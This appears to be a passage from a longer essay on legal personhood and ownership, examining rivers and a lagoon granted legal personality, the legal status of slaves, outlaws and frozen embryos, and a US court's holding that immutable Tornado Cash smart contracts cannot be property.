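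The High Court of Uttarakhand (2017) declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries and streams to be legal persons with the "rights, duties and liabilities of a living person". According to I-CONnect's *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities*, the court appointed three officials to act in the place of parents to the rivers: the director of the national programme for cleaning the Ganges, Uttarakhand's chief secretary and its advocate general.

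The comparison with idols is weak in practice. An idol usually stays in one building, where a shebait can look after it. The Ganges flows through several states and into Bangladesh, and Uttarakhand's officials have no authority over most of it. Uttarakhand appealed, asking among other things whether flood victims could now sue its chief secretary. Krishna (2017), in *Aren't Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?*, reports that India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling on 7 July 2017. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so we can't tell from it whether the court thought a river could be a person.

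Two years later, in the dispute between Hindus and Muslims over a site at Ayodhya, the same court accepted the god Ram as a legal person and ruled in his favour, but refused to recognise the site itself as one. The judges worried that if land became a person, everybody else's claims to own it would disappear. They assumed that nobody can own a person, which New Zealand's Parliament did not assume in its treatment of the farmers on the Whanganui.

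### A Spanish lagoon and an American lake

The Mar Menor is a shallow saltwater lagoon of 135 square kilometres in south-eastern Spain. Fertiliser has drained into it from the surrounding farms for decades. After large numbers of its fish died in 2019, more than 55,000 people marched in Cartagena to demand action. A citizens' petition then led to a law recognising the lagoon as a legal person, *Ley 19/2022, de 30 de septiembre, para el reconocimiento de personalidad jurídica* (BOE, 2022).

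The law makes the lagoon and its basin a legal person with rights to exist, to evolve naturally, and to protection, conservation and restoration. Its preamble describes the lagoon as passing from a mere object of protection to a subject. Anyone may sue in the lagoon's name, and anyone who wins recovers the full cost of the case. The basin covers 1,600 square kilometres, including other people's farms. The law does not transfer their land, so, as on the Whanganui, a literal reading implies that farmers own parts of a person.

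Members of the Spanish parliament challenged the law. They argued that rights are inseparable from freedom, dignity, conscience, will and responsibility, so a lagoon cannot have any. The government's lawyer answered that every legal person is a fiction that acts through human beings. In November 2024 Spain's Constitutional Court, the Tribunal Constitucional, upheld the law:

- The constitution requires the authorities to protect the environment but leaves legislators free to choose how. The court called legal personality as suitable, or unsuitable, as other tools.
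- Legal personality differs from human personality, so giving it to a lagoon takes nothing away from human dignity. The court thought that it strengthened dignity, because people need a healthy environment to live with dignity.
- The right to go to court is not limited to certain kinds of person, and companies already have it.

The dissenting judges replied that the constitution gives rights only to persons, and that protecting nature does not require making it a legal person. They also objected that the lagoon had rights but no duties. That objection would also exclude babies, as would the similar argument about Happy the elephant.

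In August 2014 toxins in Lake Erie made the tap water in Toledo, Ohio, unsafe to drink for nearly three days. In February 2019 about 60 per cent of those voting in the city approved a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". A farming business sued the next day.

In *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020), Judge Jack Zouhary of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio struck down the whole measure without deciding whether a lake can have rights. He thought the rights were too vague for anyone to know what they forbade. Catching fish, planting corn or pulling up weeds might all infringe them, and the measure exposed businesses to fines. He also found that Toledo had exceeded its powers by trying to override state law on a lake that borders four states and two countries.

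The Spanish law gives the Mar Menor nearly the same right that Zouhary found meaningless. Spain's court treated the vagueness of the lagoon's rights as a matter of how the law was drafted, which was not the court's job to correct. The different results therefore seem to have depended more on how much freedom judges allow lawmakers, and on whether a parliament or a city passed the law, than on the nature of lagoons and lakes.

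### Stone's stream

The idea behind many of these laws comes from *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a 1972 article by the American law professor Christopher Stone. Stone said he was "quite seriously proposing" legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers (quoted in Pain and Pepper, *Can Personhood Protect the Environment?*).

Stone considered a factory that pollutes a stream. A landowner downstream could sue, but might not bother, or might be polluting the stream too. If she did sue, the court would weigh her losses against the cost of cleaning up and ignore any other harm to the stream. If she won, she would get the money and would not have to spend any of it on the stream. Stone proposed that a guardian should be able to sue in the stream's name, pointing out that companies also need humans to speak for them in court. He also proposed that the court should count the damage to the stream itself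 and that the money should go towards repairing it.

This practical argument does not depend on a stream having feelings, but each of Stone's remedies is available without personhood. The American Clean Water Act, also from 1972, lets citizens sue polluters whose pollution affects them. A court can order a polluter to restore a river no matter who brought the case. Zouhary noted that Madison, Wisconsin, had restricted fertilisers containing phosphorus, which feeds algae, and that its ordinance had survived a lawsuit similar to the one against Toledo.

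The personhood laws also have little record of success. Toledo agreed to an injunction soon after the vote, so nobody enforced the Lake Erie measure. The Ganges ruling lasted less than four months. Spain's law called for the lagoon's monitoring commission to be running within three months, but the royal decree organising its representatives came more than two years later (BOE, 2025). Plaza Martín (2025) argues in *La Hidra de Lerna en el Mar Menor* that the law has created new problems. The hydroelectric diversion on the Whanganui continues.

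*Rights of Nature* (Boot, 2026) concludes that appeals to such rights have typically failed in court. The best-known exception is in Ecuador, where the Constitutional Court relied on the rights of nature in 2021 when it stopped mining in Los Cedros, a cloud forest rich in rare species. But the judges also relied on people's rights to water and to consultation, so it is hard to tell whether they would have ruled differently if the forest had no rights of its own. In New zealand, the Act was intended partly to make the water cleaner and partly to acknowledge what the iwi believe about their river. It can achieve the second aim even if nitrate levels do not fall.

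### Can anyone wrong a river?

Kurki thinks a legislature cannot make a river a legal person, even by passing a valid law that declares it one. He imagines a corrupt elite that sets up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, claims the monster is a god and appoints itself to spend the god's money. Judges might have to apply the rules, but a legal theorist need not accept that a monster now holds rights.

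Kurki's argument starts from claim-rights, such as Ali's right to be repaid when Maria owes him money. If Maria doesn't pay, she wrongs Ali. Kurki thinks only something with ultimate value can be wronged in this way. A computer has instrumental value because of what its owner can do with it. A painting may have intrinsic value, apart from any further use, but it is still valuable to the people who look at it. Ultimate value belongs to those for whose sake other things matter, and Kurki thinks only sentient beings have it. Someone who poisons a river may wrong the people and animals that depend on it, but not the river itself. By the same reasoning, a thief who strips an idol of its jewels wrongs the worshippers, not the statue. A river cannot bear duties either, since it makes no sense to ask whether it meant to flood.

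According to Kurki, Te Pou Tupua serves the people and animals that depend on the river, collectively. The Act's wording gives him some support, because it defines "health and well-being" to include economic health, and it is hard to see how a river could be economically healthy apart from the people who use it. He does not object to such laws as useful or respectful fictions.

Defenders of nature's rights often appeal to history. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Can Nature Have Rights?* (2022) compares their movement to the campaigns that stopped the law from treating enslaved people and women as property. The comparison is a good reason to distrust what seems obvious, but enslaved people could always be wronged, and Kurki's test would have included them from the start.

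Another reply is that a river has a good of its own, since pollution is in some sense bad for it. Kurki answers that this sense is too broad, because hurricanes also maintain themselves and nobody wrongs a hurricane by weakening it.

The most difficult reply for Kurki is that people in a permanent coma are not sentient, yet the law treats them as persons and most of us think they can be wronged. Kurki admits that these cases are very difficult and that his theory may imply that such people hold no rights. I think a defender of river personhood can fairly conclude that sentience isn't necessary for holding rights. But the defender still has to explain what a river has in common with a patient in a coma, who was once conscious and whose family remember them that way.

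Māori might object to this whole analysis. Kurki is right that one can respect their view of the river without adopting it, but his conclusion that the river is not a person depends on rejecting that view from the start.

### Do these laws refute the dichotomy or confirm it?

If we take the New Zealand and Spanish laws literally, they refute the claim that nothing is both a person and a thing, because private owners hold land that is part of a legal person. If Kurki is right, they don't refute it, because the person is an organisation and the riverbed is ordinary property that the organisation or a farmer owns. But then the flowing water is not a person and belongs to nobody, so, like the high seas, it is an exception to the claim that everything except persons is owned.

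Someone who believes that everything is either a person or a thing might say that these laws confirm it. Lawmakers wanted to protect a river, found that the law protects things too little, and had to call the river a person because there was no other category for it. The Spanish preamble's move from object to subject suggests that some lawmakers did think this way. Some opponents seem to as well, such as the Utah legislators who barred personhood for bodies of water and artificial intelligence in one statute.

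Lawmakers can give a river a representative without making it a legal person. The Australian state of Victoria did this in 2017, when it passed a law recognising the Yarra River as "one living and integrated natural entity" and set up a council to speak for it. Spain's Constitutional Court made the understandable mistake of listing the Yarra law among those that give ecosystems legal personality.

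## Slaves, outlaws and frozen embryos: human cases in both categories, in neither and in between

Lawmakers have made rivers legal persons and have denied some human beings that status, in whole or in part. Roman and American slaves were property, but courts also punished them as wrongdoers. Medieval English courts took away outlaws' legal protection but did not make them anyone's property. American judges disagree about whether a frozen embryo is a child, a possession or something in between.

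Slaves and outlaws were always moral persons, and no statute could change that. Their legal status is a separate question, and describing how lawyers classified them does not defend what those lawyers did. We examine these classifications to test whether someone can legally be both a person and property, or neither.

### A Roman slave's debts and crimes

A Roman slave could not own anything, and whatever he earned belonged to his master. But a master could let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, which might include money, tools, livestock, a shop or even other slaves. The master still owned the fund and could take it back at any time. Even so, slaves ran businesses with it, and some saved enough to buy their freedom.

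Suppose Stichus, a slave, runs a bakery with a peculium worth 1,000 sesterces and buys 1,500 sesterces' worth of grain on credit. If he doesn't pay, the grain merchant cannot sue him, because a slave cannot be a party to a civil lawsuit. The merchant can sue the master, but normally only for what the peculium is worth. The master may first deduct anything Stichus owes him, so if Stichus owes him 300 sesterces, the merchant gets at most 700. The master has to pay the whole debt only in special cases, such as when he told Stichus to buy the grain.

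The deduction assumes that a slave can owe money to his owner. Roman jurists admitted that such debts did not bind the slave in civil law, and called them natural debts. The jurist Papirius Fronto said that a peculium is like a human being because it is born, grows, shrinks and dies.

Even so, the peculium is weak evidence that a slave was a legal person, because Stichus had no right to keep it. The rules on wrongdoing are stronger evidence. When a slave stole or damaged something, the victim could sue the master, who had to pay damages or hand the slave over. The owner of an ox that gored someone had the same choice, but nobody could sue the ox itself, even if it had no owner. If the master sold the slave afterwards, the victim could sue the new owner. If the master freed the slave, the victim could sue the former slave himself for what he had done while he was property.

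Roman emperors also limited what masters could do. Gaius reports that under a ruling of Antoninus Pius, a master who killed his own slave without cause was as liable as someone who killed another person's slave, and an intolerably cruel master had to sell his slaves. Gaius explained that people should not misuse their rights, and he compared cruel masters to spendthrifts, whom magistrates barred from managing their own money. On that explanation, the ruling restrained bad owners without giving slaves a right.

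### Sold as property and tried as persons

South Carolina's slave code of 1740 declared slaves to be personal chattels, meaning movable property such as furniture or cattle. It also listed crimes for which courts could put them to death. Kurki quotes another clause, under which anyone who wilfully murdered a slave, including his own, had to pay £700 in local currency. The legislators explained that cruelty was unbecoming in Christians and odious to anyone with a sense of virtue or humanity.

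Kurki points out that, on the interest theory of rights, this clause gave slaves a right. But a cruelty law gives a dog a right in the same way, so the clause alone does not make a slave a person. The difference is that the same code made slaves answerable for crimes. The clause also protected slaves poorly, since someone who murdered a free person could hang, while South Carolina did not make murdering a slave a capital crime until 1821.

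James Madison described this double status in 1788 in *Federalist* No. 54, part of a series urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He was defending the clause that counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when allocating seats in Congress. Speaking through an imaginary Southerner, he wrote that slaves had "the mixed character of persons and of property". A master could sell a slave, force him to work and confine or beat him, as if he were an animal. But the law protected the slave's life against everyone, even the master, and punished the slave for violence against others.

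The argument served slaveholders, since slaves could not vote and the extra seats went to the states where they were enslaved. But Madison's Southerner also conceded that only the laws had turned slaves into property, and that if the laws restored their rights, nobody could refuse them an equal share of representation.

In 1859 a federal court in Virginia tried an enslaved woman named Amy for stealing a letter from the mail, under a statute that applied to any "person" who did so. Her lawyer argued that a slave was not a person within the meaning of the statute, and that imprisoning her would take her owner's property for public use without compensation. Chief Justice Roger Taney, sitting as a trial judge, rejected both arguments. Taney, who had held in *Dred Scott* two years earlier that black Americans could not be citizens, ruled in *United States v. Amy* that a slave was both property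 and a person. He reasoned that the owner's rights deserved legal protection, but that the slave had to obey the criminal law like anyone else.

Amy's guilt and her owner's property rights came before the same judge in the same case, and Taney did not deny either status to settle the other. This counts against the objection, which someone who thinks nothing can be both a person and a thing might raise, that she was property in private law and a person in criminal law, and so never both for the same purpose. Virginia also compensated owners when it executed their slaves, so a single hanging both punished a criminal and destroyed an owner's property.

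A better reply is that being punishable does not make someone a person. Slaves could not make enforceable contracts, legally marry or, in most Southern courts, testify against white people. Kurki notes that American slaves were not legal persons if a legal person is defined by the capacity for rights. In his earlier article he classes slaves as nonpersons at one point, and later offers them as a clearer example than corporations of something that is both owned and a person. These statements are consistent if personhood is a bundle of benefits and burdens, because slaves had the burden of criminal responsibility but few of the benefits. On that view, the claim that nothing is both a person and a thing is false, but slaves' personhood was mostly a liability to punishment.

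### Outlaws

In medieval England, a man accused of a serious crime who repeatedly failed to appear in court became an outlaw and lost his land and goods. Under early law, anyone could kill him as they could kill a wolf, so people said he bore a wolf's head.

Kurki argues that an outlaw was neither a legal person nor a legal thing, if a thing is something people can own. He had lost the rights of a person but had not become property. Courts would enforce the sale of a slave and punish anyone who stole one, but they would neither forbid nor enforce the sale of an outlaw, and carrying one off was not theft.

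| | Would a court enforce a sale? | Was taking them theft? | Was killing them a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free person | No | No, but it could be kidnapping | Yes |
| American slave | Yes | Yes | Usually, though often with a lighter penalty |
| Early medieval outlaw | No | No | No |

A man who captured an outlaw gained no ownership claim over him, although the comparison with a wolf suggests that an outlaw was unowned but open to capture, like the fox in *Pierson v. Post*. Once Pierson had caught the fox, he owned it and could have sued anyone who took it from him.

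The objection that an outlaw was merely a person stripped of rights is harder to answer. By the fourteenth century, killing an outlaw who was not resisting arrest was a crime. In later law an outlaw could not sue, but others could still sue him, and he could obtain a pardon or ask a court to reverse his outlawry because of a legal error. He sounds like a person in a very bad legal position rather than a nonperson. Kurki's argument therefore works for the wolf's head of early law, but not for the English outlaw of 1700.

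If the wolf's head was a person because he was human, then slaves were persons too, and people owned them. Someone who counts every human being as a person can still claim that everything is either a person or a thing someone owns, but not that nothing is both. If slaves were not persons because they lacked a person's rights, then the early outlaw, who had even fewer, was not a person either, and nobody owned him. Defining a person as whatever nobody can own would avoid these problems, but it would make the high seas a person.

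Under a law Virginia's colonial assembly passed in 1705, a person could lose legal protection and still have an owner. Two justices of the peace could issue a proclamation against runaway slaves in hiding, after which anyone could kill those who did not return. The colony then paid the owner for the dead slave. Early English outlaws also had no legal protection, but nobody owned them.

Kurki sees some resemblance between outlaws and today's undocumented migrants, who are not property but often lack, at least in practice, most of the rights of lawful residents. The resemblance is loose, because killing a migrant is murder. He also thinks that universal human rights have probably made human outlawry legally impossible. Outlawry therefore shows that a legal system can have such a category, but not that any human is in it now.

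### Seven embryos in Tennessee

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) creates embryos outside the body, and clinics can freeze those that patients do not use at once. Mary Sue and Junior Davis turned to IVF after she had five tubal pregnancies and a planned adoption failed. They spent $35,000 on six unsuccessful attempts. In December 1988 a clinic in Knoxville froze seven embryos left over from another attempt. Each was a cluster of four to eight cells. Two months later Junior filed for divorce. The couple agreed on all the terms of the divorce except who should have the embryos.

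The trial judge called the embryos "children in vitro", decided it was in their interest to be born, and gave Mary Sue custody. An appeals court gave the former couple joint control instead. By the time the case reached Tennessee's Supreme Court, both had remarried. Mary Sue no longer wanted to use the embryos herself but hoped to donate them to a childless couple, and Junior wanted the clinic to discard them.

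In *Davis v. Davis*, Daughtrey (1992) wrote for the court that embryos are, strictly speaking, neither persons nor property. Embryos did not count as persons because Tennessee law gave even a viable fetus a lower status than someone already born. She put them in an "interim category" and held that they deserve "special respect" because they could develop into human beings. She took this view from the American Fertility Society, whose ethics committee had described it as the most widely held. The committee thought an embryo deserved more respect than other human tissue, but less than an actual person.

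Having created the category, Daughtrey wrote that asking whether embryos were property was "not an altogether helpful question". The real dispute was whether the Davises would become parents. The court told judges to settle such disputes in this order:

- If both partners now want the same thing, follow their wishes.
- If they disagree, enforce any agreement they made earlier.
- If there is no agreement, weigh their interests. The partner who wants to avoid parenthood should ordinarily win if the other has a reasonable chance of becoming a parent in another way, and should win if the other only wants to donate the embryos.

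The Davises had no agreement, so the court weighed their interests. Junior's parents had divorced when he was five, and he had grown up in a boys' home, seeing his father only three more times. He strongly opposed having a child who would not live with both parents. Mary Sue would have to live with knowing that her treatment had been futile, but the court thought unwanted parenthood would burden Junior more. It left the clinic free to follow its normal procedure for unused embryos.

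If the court was right about the category, embryos are a counterexample to the claim that everything is either a person or a thing. But the court also said that the Davises had an interest "in the nature of ownership", because they could decide what happened to the embryos. Acting together, they could have kept them, given them away or had them destroyed, whereas the owner of a listed building may not destroy it. A defender of the dichotomy could reasonably call the Davises' interest restricted ownership. The early outlaw is a better counterexample, because nobody had anything like ownership of him.

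### Dropped embryos in Alabama

In December 2020 a hospital patient in Mobile, Alabama, wandered through an unsecured door into a fertility clinic and took several embryos out of cold storage. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the patient dropped the embryos on the floor. Three couples sued the clinic and the hospital under an 1872 statute that lets parents recover punitive damages for the wrongful death of a "minor child". They also sued for negligence, in case the courts decided that an embryo was property, not a child.

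The trial judge treated the embryos as neither children nor property, although the couples' lawyers had assumed they must be one or the other. He dismissed the wrongful-death claims because the embryos were not children. He also dismissed the negligence claims, so far as they sought the value of the embryos, because he treated the loss as one of human life, for which Alabama does not allow compensation. One couple could still sue for breach of contract and under the rules on goods left in someone's care.

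Alabama's Supreme Court reinstated the wrongful-death claims in February 2024. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* that the court had already held that "child" in the statute included an unborn child at any stage of development. The clinic and hospital wanted an exception for embryos outside a womb, but the statute contained none. Mitchell wrote that the court would have to resolve any ambiguity in favour of unborn life, because voters had amended the state constitution to protect it. The defendants warned that a ruling against them would make IVF much more expensive, and he replied that this was a matter for the legislature.

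According to the Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024), this was the first American decision to count frozen embryos as children under a wrongful-death statute. It was narrower than some headlines suggested, because Mitchell did not decide whether embryos have constitutional rights or whether destroying one could be criminal homicide. He also left the defendants free to argue that the couples' contracts, whose terms would be unusual for children, barred their claims. One couple had told the clinic to destroy any embryo frozen for more than five years, another had agreed to donate such embryos to research that would destroy them, and the third had let the clinic experiment on abnormal embryos and discard them.

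Several Alabama clinics suspended IVF treatment after the ruling. Less than three weeks later, the governor signed a statute protecting people who provide or receive IVF services from lawsuits and prosecution over the damage or death of an embryo. It did not apply to cases already in court. People can still sue the manufacturers of IVF equipment, but can recover only the price of the affected treatment cycle.

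The legislature did not reject the court's view that embryos are children, so an Alabama embryo can still be a child under the 1872 statute. Yet its parents cannot sue a clinic that carelessly destroys it during treatment, and if faulty equipment destroys it, they can get a refund. Kant held that only things have a price, but the legislature put a price on the loss of what the court had called a child.

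### Two Virginia judges

Honeyhline and Jason Heidemann had one daughter through IVF and had two embryos left in storage. They divorced in 2018 after agreeing to leave the embryos with the clinic until they reached a further agreement or a court decided. Cancer treatment had left her infertile, and in 2019 she asked to use the embryos. He refused. A judge held that it was too late to divide the embryos as marital property, so she tried a partition suit, which co-owners use to divide property or have it sold.

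Virginia's partition statute covers "goods or chattels". In December 2022, Judge Richard Gardiner of Fairfax County Circuit Court ruled against Honeyhline Heidemann, who wanted to use the statute to divide frozen embryos, partly because he thought it covered only goods on land that was being divided. He changed his mind two months later in *Honeyhline Heidemann v. Jason Heidemann* (2023), after tracing the statute to an 1849 version about dividing "slaves, goods or chattels" and an 1819 law about dividing slaves among heirs. Because Virginia treated slaves as movable property by then, he concluded that the statute had never been limited to goods on land. He also found no law against selling embryos, and reasoned that they could therefore be valued and sold and might count as goods.

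Gardiner used the old statutes to settle whether the goods had to be on land. He did not say that embryos were like slaves. He concluded that embryos might be goods partly because no law banned their sale. That is a poor test, because Virginia also has no law against selling things that nobody can own, such as numbers. He also relied on the couple's divorce agreement, which dealt with the embryos under the heading "Division of Personal Property". Fortune (2023) quoted a lawyer who knew of no other American judge who had concluded that people could buy and sell embryos.

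Gardiner's ruling only let the case go ahead. Another judge, Dontaè Bugg, heard the trial and dismissed the suit in March 2025, nearly ten months after closing arguments (Diaz, 2025, *Judge finds frozen embryos are not divisible property in cancer survivor's case*). In Fairfax County Circuit Court's *Honeyhline Heidemann v. Jason Heidemann* (2025), Bugg objected to relying on a statute from before the abolition of slavery. He thought the later removal of the word "slaves" supported the principle that courts should not partition human beings or, "by extension", the embryos they have created. He also noted that the partition rules call for a real estate appraiser and a real estate broker, and that under the couple's agreement, headings had no effect on its meaning.

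The point about appraisers is a good reason to think that legislators did not have embryos in mind. The argument from the removal of "slaves" is weaker, because it shows only that courts should not divide up people. The Heidemanns were disputing whether embryos are like people in this respect.

Bugg accepted that people can have "ownership interests" in embryos, but did not say who could exercise them when the owners disagree. The 2018 agreement keeps the embryos in storage, so Jason Heidemann can stop his former wife from using them by continuing to refuse. Daughtrey had criticised joint control in the Davis case because it gave one partner such a veto. Courthouse News quoted Honeyhline Heidemann's lawyer as saying he disagreed with the ruling and would consider an appeal.

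### Whether "in between" gave judges a rule

Courts in other states have adopted the Tennessee view that embryos are neither persons nor property. Bugg cites a 2023 decision in Maryland and a 2024 decision in Indiana. Under a Louisiana statute, by contrast, an embryo is a "biological human being" and does not belong to the people who provided the egg and sperm. Moving an embryo from Tennessee to Alabama may change its legal status, but whatever moral status it has cannot depend on the state where it is stored.

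Putting embryos between persons and property let the Tennessee court rule out treating a divorcing couple's dispute over embryos as a custody case, in which a judge would have to ask what was best for the embryo and could ignore the couple's earlier agreement. But it didn't settle which of the Davises should win. The judges decided that by comparing how each outcome would affect the two adults. Although the court said embryos deserved "special respect", the clinic could still discard them.

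A Virginia case suggests that the judges in the Davis case did not need the in-between category. In *Jessee v. Jessee* (2021), as Fairfax County Circuit Court explains, a divorcing couple agreed to treat their embryos as a type of property. The state's Court of Appeals still told judges to consider why the couple had undergone IVF, whether the partner who wanted the embryos could have biological children in another way, and how heavily parenthood would burden the partner who did not. These are largely the considerations that decided the Davis case, so whether embryos are called property or something in between may make little difference to what judges weigh.

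An in-between status can have definite rules if someone writes them. Many countries, for example, allow scientists to study an embryo only up to 14 days after fertilisation. This rule gives embryos more protection than ordinary tissue but less than children.

Under United Kingdom law since 1990, a clinic may store or use a couple's embryo only while both of them consent, and either can withdraw consent until the embryo is implanted. Natallie Evans and her partner created six embryos in 2001, shortly before surgeons removed her ovaries because of precancerous tumours. They later separated and he withdrew his consent, so she lost her only chance of having a genetically related child. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the British rule in 2007 by 13 votes to 4. Many people think the result was cruel, and the Tennessee test might have favoured her. But the British judges could apply the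 consent rule without deciding whether an embryo was a person or property.

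## Software that a court held nobody can own

In November 2024 an American appeals court held that some computer programs are not property and cannot be, although several of the people who wrote them were well known. The ruling conflicts with the belief that every thing has or could have an owner. Someone who believes this might set aside the high seas because nobody made them, but people made these programs. A chair belongs to whoever makes it, unless it belongs to an employer or a customer. If making something guaranteed it an owner, robots would all have owners too, as Joanna Bryson says they do.

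### How Tornado Cash worked

The programs run on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a public record, or blockchain, of payments in a digital currency called ether. Each account has a public address and a private key that works like a password. Anyone can see what one address has paid another, so somebody who learns who uses an address can trace that person's other payments.

A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that carries out fixed steps when someone sends it money or instructions. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, gives the example of a program that creates a digital item and assigns it to whoever pays for it. Some smart contracts have a manager who can change them. Others are immutable, meaning nobody can change them or remove them from the blockchain.

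Tornado Cash, which developers launched in 2019, used smart contracts to hide where money came from. Suppose Priya pays 100 ether into a pool that accepts only deposits of that size, and receives a secret password. A week later she uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Anyone can connect the two payments if she is the only user, but if a thousand other people have also deposited and withdrawn 100 ether, an onlooker cannot tell which withdrawal is hers.

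One user, Tyler Almeida, donated to the Ukrainian war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. The US Treasury concluded that Tornado Cash had also helped to launder more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a hacking group backed by North Korea, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

At first the developers could update the pools. In 2020 they held what they called a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. Each participant added a secret random number to the cryptography that checks withdrawals, so that nobody could forge a withdrawal unless all of them colluded. As part of the ceremony, the developers also removed their own permission to update the code. This made at least twenty contracts, including the pools, immutable, and nobody can reverse that.

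Other parts of Tornado Cash could still be changed. Ethereum charges a fee for each withdrawal, and a user who pays it from an account known to be hers reveals her identity. Middlemen called relayers therefore pay the fee, then deduct it and their own charge from the money they pass on. A changeable contract keeps the register of relayers, collects a further fee from them, and pays it to people who hold a digital token called TORN and have signed up to vote with it. These voters can add new features but cannot change the pools.

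### Why the case turned on the word "property"

The Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The main statute it relied on, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The Treasury therefore had to show that a foreign person had an interest in some property. It described Tornado Cash as an organisation and the smart contracts as that organisation's property. Six users sued, arguing that Tornado Cash was not a person and that the immutable contracts were not property.

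The trial judge, Robert Pitman, sided with the Treasury on every point. In his *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), he found that the founders, developers and token holders formed an association because they had joined together for a common purpose. Many token holders never vote, but that is also true of many shareholders.

Pitman also found that the contracts were property. The Treasury's regulations define property to include "contracts of any nature whatsoever". In a unilateral contract, one side makes a promise that anyone can accept by doing something, such as finding a lost cat for a reward. The owner of a vending machine makes a similar offer to anyone with a coin. Pitman thought that the developers had made such an offer by advertising the pools and publishing the code for people to use. He did not think it mattered that the pools ran without human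 help or that nobody could change them.

Pitman found the necessary property interest in the fees, because about 84 per cent of transactions went through relayers. The users replied that a power company profits from hot weather but has no property interest in it. Pitman answered that the company does own its equipment, which he thought the contracts more closely resembled. The users also complained that the Treasury was sanctioning "abstract and ownerless" code. Pitman called this argument circular because it assumed that the code had no owner.

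| | Trial judge (2023) | Appeals court (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Is Tornado Cash an entity that the Treasury can sanction? | Yes, an association | Did not decide |
| Are the immutable contracts property? | Yes, as a kind of contract | No, because nobody can own them |
| Does Tornado Cash have an interest in them? | Yes, through the fees | Did not decide |

### The appeals court's reasoning

The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed Pitman's decision without a dissent. Earlier in 2024 the Supreme Court had told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to government agencies. Willett, who wrote the opinion, therefore started from the ordinary meaning of "property" in 1977. He argued as follows:

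- Property is whatever someone can own, as dictionaries and earlier Supreme Court decisions confirm.
- An owner's control need not be absolute, but there has to be some, and the right to exclude other people is among its most important parts.
- Nobody can exclude anyone from the immutable contracts. The developers cannot alter, delete or switch off the pools, and even under the sanctions North Korean hackers could still take their money out.
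- The immutable contracts are therefore not property.

Willett thought the Treasury's own definition led to the same result, because everything on its list is something people can own. He also denied that the pools were contracts, because a contract needs two parties and a user who deposits ether in a pool has no other party to deal with. The owner of a vending machine can restock it, unplug it or destroy it, but the developers could not shut down a pool.

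The Treasury also called the pools "services", another item on its list. Willett replied that they were tools for providing a service. He added that a homeowner may have a right to rubbish collection without owning the rubbish collector. The fees came from the changeable register of relayers, not from the pools.

He accepted, however, that people can own some changeable smart contracts, in the sense that the developers can disconnect an old one and replace it. Someone who runs a changeable mixing program can also make a real contract with its users, because that person takes charge of the deposits. On this reasoning, a program can become unownable when its developers give up the permission to change it, even if it goes on mixing ether exactly as before.

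The idea of ownership as a bundle of rights seems to fit such software well enough, since the developers had given up every power that might have gone into the bundle. The property-law blog Inverse Condemnation followed the court's reasoning but found the fit poor.

### Can something have an owner who cannot control it?

The weakest step in Willett's argument is the one from control to ownership. A company that loses contact with a satellite can no longer steer it or switch it off, but still owns it. Under the Outer Space Treaty, launching an object into space does not change who owns it. If somebody brought the satellite back, the company could demand its return. Law can also exclude people where technology cannot. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the pools, even though the software would still have accepted their money.

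The developers meant to give up the pools, whereas the company never meant to give up its satellite. But giving something up does not by itself make it impossible to own, since a passer-by can become the owner of an abandoned chair. The pools differ from the chair because nobody can take them over. If Grotius was right that nobody can own what nobody can occupy, Willett's conclusion follows, and Grotius's reasoning now applies better to the pools than to the sea.

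Although no single person controls the Tornado Cash pools, Ethereum's users could in principle alter them together, much as states could make the high seas ownable by changing the rules. In 2016 a hacker drained about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund that ran on a smart contract. Most of Ethereum's users then switched to new software that altered the record so that investors could get their money back. Doing the same to a Tornado Cash pool would take agreement among thousands of people, none of whom could reasonably be called the owner.

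Even before this case, some things people had made belonged to nobody. Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, and no one can now buy the rights to it. *Hamlet* is free for everyone because the law limits how long copyright lasts, whereas the makers of the pools engineered them to be beyond anyone's control. The makers may still hold copyright in the text of the program, but that would not let them stop a pool or take money out of it. If the court was right, the fact that people made the pools does not mean that someone owns them.

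The ruling interprets only one sanctions statute, and a court deciding a case about tax or theft might read "property" more broadly. The pools also weren't agents. A pool does nothing until someone makes a deposit or enters a password, and neither side in the case suggested that the pools had interests or made decisions. A robot, unlike a pool, has a body that someone can lock up, so the ruling gives no reason to think that robots in general can't be owned.

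### The end of the sanctions and the trial of Roman Storm

The Treasury did not appeal but asked Pitman to confine the judgment to the immutable contracts. According to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, the Treasury argued that the appeals court had not settled whether the changeable contracts were property or whether Tornado Cash was an entity. In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury then told the court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March. The users said this was not enough, and in late April Pitman permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions, as Keely (2025) reported in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*.

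Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the power to upgrade their contracts may expose those contracts to sanctions again. That gives developers an incentive to give up control, which is worrying because nobody can then repair a fault or shut out a thief.

The people who built the pools could still be prosecuted, even though nobody owned the pools. In August 2023 American prosecutors charged two of the three founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The charges were based on the two men's alleged role in creating, operating and promoting Tornado Cash (Mondaq's *The Storm Continues*), so they did not depend on whether anyone owned it.

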